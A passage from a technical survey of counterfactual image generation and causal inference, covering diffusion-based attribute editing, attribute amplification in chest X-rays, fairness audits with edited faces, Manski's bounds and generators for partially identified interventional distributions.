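3. *Prediction* recomputes whatever depends on S and keeps the background factors. The hair is now 10 + 20 + 4 = 34 cm long, and the program redraws the picture with the same pose and lighting.

Whether the hair changes depends on the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. If the graph has no arrow from sex to hair length, the hair stays at 14 cm. The direction of an arrow also matters. If an arrow runs from sex to beard, changing a bearded man into a woman should usually remove the beard, but adding a beard to a woman should not change her sex.

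Nobody can write down such equations for every pixel, so in 2020 Pawlowski and colleagues introduced *deep structural causal models*, which use neural networks instead. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which each attribute has an invertible network, so the program can compute that attribute's background factor exactly. For the image, later versions use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder infers the background factors approximately. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) combined an encoder with a separate generator network. They tested classifiers on the edited picture and on a reconstruction of the original, so that flaws in the reconstruction would not count as effects of the edit.

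### Running a diffusion model backwards

Current methods mostly use diffusion models. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) builds on a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. For abduction, the method runs this sampler backwards from the photograph to noise, with the person's actual attributes as input. It then changes the attributes and runs the sampler forwards from the same noise.

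The recovered noise mainly stores the layout of the picture, and the edit can turn the face into someone else's. *Semantic abduction* therefore adds an encoder that summarises the photograph in a short code. The network receives this code at every step, both when turning the image into noise and when turning the noise back into an image.

Changing the attribute also tends to have little effect on a diffusion model's output, so Rasal and colleagues use classifier-free guidance during prediction. Their guidance scale is 1 when guidance is off, equivalent to w = 0 in the earlier formula.

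They evaluate the edits with three tests derived from the logic of counterfactuals:

- *Composition*: if the program changes nothing, it should return the original picture.
- *Effectiveness*: a separate classifier should find the new attribute in the edited picture.
- *Reversibility*: changing the attribute and then changing it back should restore the original.

The table shows results for adding or removing glasses in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA. Effectiveness is the classifier's F1 score, where 100 is perfect. The other columns are errors or distances, so lower is better. Identity change is the perceptual distance between the edited picture and an unedited reconstruction.

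| Method | Effectiveness | Composition error | Reversal error | Identity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, no guidance | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.119 |
| Noise only, guidance scale 2 | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.211 | 0.171 |
| Noise and code, no guidance | 93.3 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| Noise and code, guidance scale 2 | 96.9 | 0.130 | 0.185 | 0.096 |

Guidance makes the edit more reliable but changes more of the person. The code limits these unwanted changes but makes the edit somewhat less effective. A refinement called *dynamic abduction* adjusts the "no request" input at each step to keep the guided path close to the original one, which better preserves backgrounds, hairstyles and skin tone.

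No single test is enough, because a program that returned every picture unchanged would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. An earlier diffusion method, DiffSCM, came close to doing this on handwritten digits. Its reversal error was about half that of semantic abduction, but only 17% of its edited pictures showed the requested digit, compared with 97% for semantic abduction.

The edits can also pick up associations from the training data. In preliminary experiments, changing a smile sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues therefore added sex, lipstick, baldness and hats as inputs to the network and held them fixed. They let the mouth change because their graph has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth.

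### Causal-Adapter

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trains a smaller network alongside it, which avoids training a diffusion model for each dataset. Each attribute that has causes in the graph gets an equation like the one for hair length, a learned function of its causes plus a noise term. Each attribute also gets an artificial word in the prompt that shifts with the attribute's value. An extra loss pushes the words for different attributes apart to weaken the associations between those attributes.

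On CelebA, with a graph of age, sex, beards and baldness, the effectiveness score was 99.9 for changing sex but only 52.1 for beards and 58.8 for baldness. When adding a beard to a woman's face, a plain version without the artificial words or the extra loss also made the face more masculine, while the full method produced a bearded woman.

For glasses in CelebA-HQ, *Causal-Adapter* reports an effectiveness of 99.3 and a reversal error of 0.049, against 96.9 and 0.185 for the guided version of semantic abduction (last row of the table). The unguided version is a fairer comparison because its reversal error, 0.048, is almost the same as Causal-Adapter's. Causal-Adapter's effectiveness is six points higher than that version's.

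Results on a synthetic dataset show how much the causal graph matters. Its pictures contain a pendulum, a light and a shadow, and physics determines the correct shadow. After the program moved the light, the error in the shadow's length was 0.235 with no graph, 0.104 with a wrong one and 0.051 with the right one. Without a graph, moving the light sometimes moved the pendulum as well. For faces, no physical law determines the correct result, such as how long a man's hair would be if he were a woman.

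### Attribute amplification

Editing one attribute of an image can strengthen others that were meant to stay the same. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found this *attribute amplification* when they edited race, sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital dataset. Their causal graph treats these three attributes as independent of one another.

Their deep structural causal model often ignored the new attribute after ordinary training. The established remedy was to fine-tune it with a classifier, rewarding images in which the classifier confidently recognised every attribute, including the unchanged ones. Suppose the classifier gives a patient with a mild effusion a 65% probability of disease. When the model changes the patient's race, the fine-tuning also pushes this probability towards 100%, so the effusion looks more obvious in the edited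 X-ray, and a healthy patient likewise looks healthier.

The table shows how well classifiers trained on real X-rays recognise each attribute. The scores are AUCs in percent. For disease, the AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with an effusion above a random patient without one.

| Test images | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
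| Sex changed, no fine-tuning | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex changed, ordinary fine-tuning | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex changed, soft labels | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, changing the patient's sex in an image cut the classifier's ranking errors for disease from 5.8% to 2.2%. This drop is a bad sign, because changing sex should not make disease easier to detect.

The last row shows the fix that Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues propose. For attributes that should stay the same, the target becomes a soft label, which is the classifier's probability for the original X-ray. An X-ray given a probability of 65% should therefore still get 65% after the edit. The fix also made the edited X-rays more useful as training data. A disease classifier trained only on sex-edited X-rays scored 94.0 on real ones when the edits were made with soft labels and 89.8 when they weren't.

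Guidance can cause amplification even without this fine-tuning. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that a single guidance weight exaggerates every attribute in the request, including those that merely describe the person as they already are. In their examples, making a person smile also made them look older and added glasses. Their method uses separate weights:

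guided prediction = prediction(no request) + ω₁ · [prediction(changed attributes) − prediction(no request)] + ω₂ · [prediction(other attributes) − prediction(no request)]

The changed attributes include everything downstream of the edit in the causal graph. The formula assumes that the changed and unchanged attributes are independent given the noisy image, which is similar to the condition CoInD enforces in training. When the program changed sex in chest X-rays, the intended change in AUC was 7.6 points. The unintended change was 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 for ordinary guidance.

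Amplification can invalidate a fairness test. If an edit turns an image of a man with a mild effusion into one of a woman with a severe effusion, a diagnostic program should assign a higher probability to effusion. A tester who assumed that only sex had changed would wrongly conclude that the program treats women differently.

### Edited faces as a fairness test

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used human judges to guard against such errors. They changed the sex of people in 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of faces, using an image editor that follows written instructions. Five annotators checked each pair of original and edited photographs against a list of ten features, such as facial hair, jawline and make-up. Only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs received at least three favourable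 votes, so about two-thirds and three-quarters of the edits failed, respectively. Five other annotators then confirmed that the sex had changed correctly in more than 96% of the remaining pairs.

A classifier is counterfactually fair on these pairs if its prediction is the same for both images in each pair. Jung and colleagues compared the rate of flipped predictions with the equalised-odds gap between women and men. The table gives the results for recognising blond hair in CelebA. The last column shows how often predictions flipped when an editor changed only hair length.

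| Training | Accuracy | Flips when sex changes | Equalised-odds gap | Flips when hair length changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Penalty on differences within pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

Penalising the classifier for treating the original and edited pictures differently made it more counterfactually fair but slightly widened the gap between the groups. Jung and colleagues explain this with attributes, such as hair length, that are correlated with sex but not caused by it. A correct edit doesn't change hair length, so a classifier can rely on it and still be counterfactually fair, just as a counterfactually fair predictor can violate demographic parity.

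They prove that the equalised-odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier cannot exceed a measure of its sensitivity to this other attribute. A sensitive classifier may therefore have a large gap, but it doesn't have to. The penalty appears to increase this sensitivity, perhaps because a classifier that can no longer use a person's apparent sex relies more on hair length.

To fix this, they train a new classifier to match the average of the internal features that an ordinarily trained classifier computes for the two pictures in a pair. This *distillation* greatly reduced the gap. Its flip rate is higher than the penalty's, but with 230 pairs the difference is about four people.

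The finding depends on the causal graph having no arrow from sex to hair length. If sex did influence hair length, a correct edit would change the hair too, and a classifier that relied on hair length would fail the counterfactual test.

### Sixteen versions of one X-ray

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generate 16 versions of each chest X-ray instead of one, combining two sexes with eight ages from 20 to 90. They measure the classifier's average and worst losses over these versions, and how often its diagnosis differs from its diagnosis for the original.

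To find out whether such measures detect bias, they built classifiers with known faults. In one series, they added a constant to the classifier's score for pleural effusion whenever the patient was female:

| Constant added for women | Loss on the original X-rays | Average loss over the 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

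The ordinary loss barely changes with the first two increases in bias, while the counterfactual loss rises every time. Across nine such increases, involving both sex and age, the ordinary loss rose in an average of 6.3 of the nine and the counterfactual loss in 8.7.

The flip rate doesn't require a doctor's diagnosis, which helps where labels are scarce, but its absolute value is hard to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested their classifiers on a second hospital dataset, 14.3% of diagnoses flipped for the classifier without added bias, compared with 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The 14.3% may reflect a bias the classifier had learned by itself, or edits that altered signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their measures depend on the generator's causal validity.

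Formal tests also raise false alarms. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) applies standard significance tests to a classifier's predictions for original and edited images. On synthetic data, where the biased classifiers were known, the method caught 96.1% of them but also flagged 22.0% of the fair ones. Better generators may reduce such errors. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts large pretrained image models to this task and reports more faithful edits from less data. It also uses the edited X-rays to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading cues.

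### Why nobody can check the edits against the truth

No photograph exists of the same person at the same moment with a different sex. Composition, effectiveness and reversibility are substitutes for this missing comparison, and an edit can pass all three and still be wrong. Suppose that the true equation for hair length is not the one given earlier but

hair length = 10 + 20 · S + (1 − 2S) · U

For men, the two equations are identical. For women, the new equation subtracts U instead of adding it, but since U's values are symmetric around zero, women's hair lengths have the same distribution as before. The man with 14 cm hair still has U = 4, but as a woman he would have hair of 30 − 4 = 26 cm instead of 34 cm. Both equations return 14 cm if the program leaves his sex unchanged, or changes it and then changes it back. Lengths of 26 cm and 34 cm are equally typical for women, so a classifier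 would accept both. More photographs would not help to choose between the equations.

The same ambiguity arises in neural networks with thousands of background factors. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that different codes can explain the same photographs equally well and lead to different edits. They also cannot guarantee that the code contains no information about the attribute they are changing, and they assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues similarly assume that every X-ray arises from the sensitive attribute and a set of factors independent of it, and that a network can recover those factors from the image.

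A flipped prediction shows that the classifier responds to some difference between the two pictures, but attributing the flip to sex requires the causal graph and the assumptions about background factors. Testers can at least check how much their verdict depends on the graph. Causal-Adapter lets a user replace the graph without retraining the diffusion model, so a tester could run the same audit with and without an arrow from sex to hair length and report both results.

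## When the data do not determine the counterfactual distribution

The mixture formula gives the correct counterfactual distribution P(Y(a)) only if the identifying assumptions hold, though these are weaker than the assumptions needed to edit one particular photograph. If one of the identifying assumptions fails, several distributions can fit the same data equally well. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* when the data are compatible with more than one value of it.

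### Missing combinations, labels and causes

Suppose that 200 of the 500 women in the invented collection are blond, as before, but none of the 500 men are. Blond men should make up half of the counterfactual distribution for "blond", and no photograph shows what they look like. If 10% of the blond women wear glasses, the share of people with glasses in the whole distribution is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × g

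where g is the unknown share among blond men. The result can be anything from 5% to 55%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) computes ranges like this one by inserting the lowest and highest possible values only for the cases that never occur. A trained generator may still return pictures of blond men, but they then depend on an assumption such as CoInD's, that the effects of sex and hair colour add together.

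The gap also affects features that seem unrelated to sex. Dance and colleagues' theorem about flows that leave backgrounds unchanged assumes that, among blond people, the background does not depend on sex. This holds trivially here because all the blond people are women, so it does not constrain the backgrounds of blond men. The proof therefore needs positivity.

Collecting more photographs can supply a missing combination of attributes only if that combination occurs in the population, which rules out bearded newborns but not blond men. If 0.5% of the men in the population are blond, a sample of 500 men has an 8% chance of including none of them, and a larger sample is more likely to include some.

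A missing label is easier to repair. Suppose the data again include the 50 blond men, and 150 of the 200 blond women are under 40, compared with half of all the women. If nobody recorded age, correcting for sex alone produces the right share of women, but 75% of them are under 40 instead of 50%. Age is visible in the photographs, so annotators or a classifier can add the labels afterwards.

Developers can't do this for a confounder that leaves no reliable trace in the pictures. They sometimes train a variational autoencoder to infer such a variable, as Hu and Li did for their restaurant reviews. Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck (2023), in *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment*, warn that infinitely many versions of the latent variable produce the same distribution of observed data, so adjusting for the one the network learned can give a completely wrong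 answer. Adjustment can fail even for a recorded confounder if developers train all parts of the model together. Israel and colleagues construct a case in which the model's version of the confounder drifts away from the recorded values, and the result is the ordinary conditional distribution again. They avoid this by first fitting the confounder's distribution and the outcome model to the data, then keeping both fixed.

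### Two explanations for one table

Suppose that the 1,000 photographs also differ in where the photographer took them:

| | Studio portrait | Other photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 150 | 100 |
| Not blond | 150 | 600 |

One explanation is that photographers invite 60% of blond people into a studio and 20% of everyone else. Under this explanation, if everyone were blond, 60% of the photographs would be studio portraits.

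Another possibility is that hair colour has no effect. In this case, the collection includes 300 actors, all photographed in studios, and half of them are blond. None of the other 700 people were photographed in a studio, and 100 of them are blond. This produces the same table, but dyeing everyone's hair would leave the share of studio portraits at 30%. If nobody recorded who is an actor, no analysis of the table can determine which explanation is correct.

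A more powerful network doesn't help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that networks can represent any causal model with finitely many observed values. It also proves that, for almost all such models, networks that match the observed data perfectly can still predict different results for interventions. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) extends this result to images.

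Knowing the causal graph may determine the distribution but not individual edits, as with the two equations for a man's hair length. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the graph and the observed data together never determine how individual images would change.

### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 that data still limit the answer when nothing is known about confounding. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives the limits by splitting the population into those who have the chosen value and those who do not. Let Y = 1 stand for a studio portrait and A = a for blond hair:

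P(Y(a)=1) = P(Y=1 | A=a) · P(A=a) + P(Y(a)=1 | A≠a) · P(A≠a)

By consistency, the first product is the observed share of blond people in studio portraits, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The only unknown is P(Y(a)=1 | A≠a), the share of studio portraits there would be among the other 750 people if they were blond. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

0.15 ≤ P(Y(a)=1) ≤ 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90

The 30% and 60% from the two explanations both fall inside the interval. The interval's width always equals the share of people without the chosen value, so the bounds are least informative when the chosen value is rare. If nobody were blond, the share of studio portraits would lie between 15% and 40%.

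Subtracting the two intervals shows that making everyone blond rather than not blond could change the share by anything from −25 to +75 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions the data are never enough to establish that the chosen attribute has an effect.

Assumptions narrow the range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* discusses one called *monotonicity*, which here means that blond hair never keeps anyone out of a studio portrait. The 150 people with other hair colours who are in studio portraits would then stay there if their hair were blond, which raises the lower bound from 15% to 30%.

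### Several generators instead of one

Bounds limit a single number but do not produce images. Chen and colleagues developed CAUVADE (Causal Variational Deep Embedding), which trains several image generators that fit the same data but predict different results for the same intervention.

CAUVADE is a variational autoencoder with a hidden confounder C that takes one of K values, called clusters. To generate an image under an intervention, the program draws a cluster and a latent code from their overall distributions, sets the chosen attribute to the requested value, and decodes the image. Only the chosen attribute needs labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, models whose confounder takes finitely many values can come arbitrarily close to both the observed and the interventional image distributions of any compatible causal model.

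The training loss is

data-fit terms − γ · H

where H is the average entropy of the cluster assignment, or how uncertain the model is about which cluster an image came from. Raising γ rewards this uncertainty and leads training to a different explanation of the data. In the studio example, a model whose clusters separate actors from other people could predict 30%, while one whose clusters carry no such information could predict 60%.

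When the weight γ is close to 0, the change in the predicted images grows in proportion to γ, but the data-fit terms worsen only in proportion to its square. Reducing γ to a tenth of its value therefore reduces the change in the images to a tenth and the loss of fit to a hundredth. This theorem covers only small weights, and the experiments used values up to 100, so developers still have to check each generator against the data.

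Chen and colleagues built datasets with a known confounder and hid it from the models. In their Color-MNIST, the user requests the digit 0 or 1, and the background is green or blue. In CelebA, the user requests a young or an older person, the outcome is whether the face has heavy make-up, and the confounder is whether annotators called the person attractive. ANCM is Pan and Bareinboim's earlier method, which needs a causal graph and more labels. The table gives the percentage of images with a blue background for Color-MNIST and with heavy make-up for CelebA.

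| | Blue, digit 0 | Blue, digit 1 | Make-up, older | Make-up, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 61 | 78 | 46 | 31 |
| True result of the intervention | 40 | 60 | 33 | 46 |
| Manski's bounds | 28–82 | 42–88 | 26–73 | 14–67 |
| Ordinary diffusion model | 58 | 77 | 51 | 35 |
| ANCM | 58 | 62 | 49 | 48 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 0 | 57 | 61 | 42 | 44 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 1 | 54 | 56 | 57 | 51 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 10 | 49 | 54 | 48 | 48 |
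| CAUVADE, γ = 100 | 72 | 83 | 40 | 39 |

CAUVADE produces a spread of answers, but in two of the four columns (digit 0 and older people) the true result lies outside that spread. A better fit to the data does not identify the better generator either. On Color-MNIST, the error in the joint shares of digit and colour was lower at γ = 100 (0.008) than at γ = 0 (0.052), but both predictions were furthest from the truth at γ = 100.

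All the generators in the table, including the uncorrected diffusion model, stay within Manski's bounds. This is a weak test because the observed conditional share always lies within those bounds. In a version with four digits and three colours, CAUVADE predicted almost the same mix of colours for every digit (about 25% blue each time, although the true shares ranged from 18% to 54%), and all 12 predictions still fell within the bounds.

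### Why retraining hides the uncertainty

A common way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to train it several times from different random starts. On Color-MNIST, repeated runs of ANCM differed by 3 percentage points for digit 0 and about 1 point for digit 1, and runs of CAUVADE at γ = 0 differed by 2 and 3 points. The ranges consistent with the data are much wider, at 54 points for digit 0 and 46 for digit 1. A developer who relied on the agreement between runs would think the answer was nearly certain, but for digit 0 it would be wrong by almost 20 points. Chen and colleagues do not establish why the runs agree so closely.

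Varying γ explores more of the range compatible with the data, but Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that it covers the whole range or that its extremes are the tightest possible bounds. The value of γ does not measure the strength of the confounding, and raising it does not necessarily bring predictions closer to the truth. The spread of predictions also depends on the number of clusters. For digit 0, the predictions within the bounds ran from 39% to 74% with four clusters, which includes the true value of 40%. With six clusters they ran from 59% to 81%, which excludes it. With two clusters, half of the predictions violated the bounds.

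The third experiment used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with pneumonia as the requested attribute. The hidden confounder combined the patient's age with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. CAUVADE's generated images had a Fréchet inception distance of 277 to 290 from unconfounded X-rays, against 355 for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 408 for ANCM. All of these distances are very large, and they also reflect general image quality, so the improvement does not show that CAUVADE removed the influence of age.

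### When a causal graph settles the answer

Observed data can sometimes determine the result of an intervention even when there is a hidden confounder. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) presents ID-GEN, an algorithm that checks whether this is the case for a given causal graph. If it is, ID-GEN trains a set of ordinary conditional generators and connects them so that the last one produces samples from the distribution under the intervention.

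In one of their graphs, a doctor makes a diagnosis from an X-ray and writes a report from the diagnosis alone. The hospital is unrecorded and influences both the X-ray's appearance and the style of the report. A model trained directly on pairs of X-rays and reports would learn to imitate a hospital's style whenever it recognised that hospital's X-rays. The chain avoids this:

1. One generator draws a diagnosis s from the user's X-ray x.
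2. The program picks another X-ray x′ at random from the dataset.
3. A second generator writes a report r from s and x′.

This samples from

P(r | do(x)) = Σₛ P(s | x) · Σₓ′ P(x′) · P(r | x′, s)

Suppose that one hospital's X-rays carry a visible marker and its doctors write long reports. The second generator still tends to produce long reports when the marker is present, but the marker now comes from the random X-ray instead of the user's. The mix of report styles is therefore the same whichever X-ray the user supplies, while the medical content depends on the diagnosis. If the confounder is recorded, the chain reduces to plug-in generation.

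The guarantee requires the correct graph, generators that have learned their distributions correctly, and positivity for every combination of variable values. Positivity is hard to satisfy here because the second generator has to handle a diagnosis of pneumonia paired with an X-ray of healthy lungs. The graph must also rule out any direct influence of the X-ray on the report. ID-GEN reports failure when the data do not determine the answer, as it would for the studio portraits if the graph allowed both an effect of hair colour and a hidden common cause.

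Rahman and colleagues tested a more complicated graph with coloured digits, in which six colours should each appear in 17% of the outputs. An ordinary conditional model drew 45% green digits and 2% magenta ones, while ID-GEN's shares ranged from 11% to 24%. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.27 to about 0.13. (The paper gives twice these values because it omits the factor ½.)

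An existing model can also serve as one component of a larger model. When Rahman and colleagues used EGSDE, which edits images of men to look like women, as a component, a classifier newly labelled 25% of the people as young. They attribute this to the association between sex and age in CelebA.

### Choosing a mixture or predicting an intervention

To have 30% of the generated blond people appear in studio portraits, the same share as in the whole collection, one can keep 43 of the 150 studio portraits of blond people and all 100 of the other photographs of them. This requires labels for the setting and enough photographs of each kind. It requires no causal assumptions, so one does not need to know whether actors or photographers explain the table.

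The claim that 30% of the photographs would be studio portraits if everyone were blond depends on the second explanation, or on another causal assumption that gives the same number. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) therefore recommends interpreting generated samples as draws from a counterfactual distribution identified under the chosen assumptions. Most complaints about who appears in generated pictures are about the mixture, but the policymaker with the new treatment needs the causal claim.

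Some uses that involve no intervention still need an untestable assumption. Luedtke and Fukumizu note that DoubleGen also applies to missing data, with A recording whether an output is available. If an archive has lost some photographs, the corrected generator can imitate the complete archive, provided the lost photographs resembled the surviving ones with the same X.
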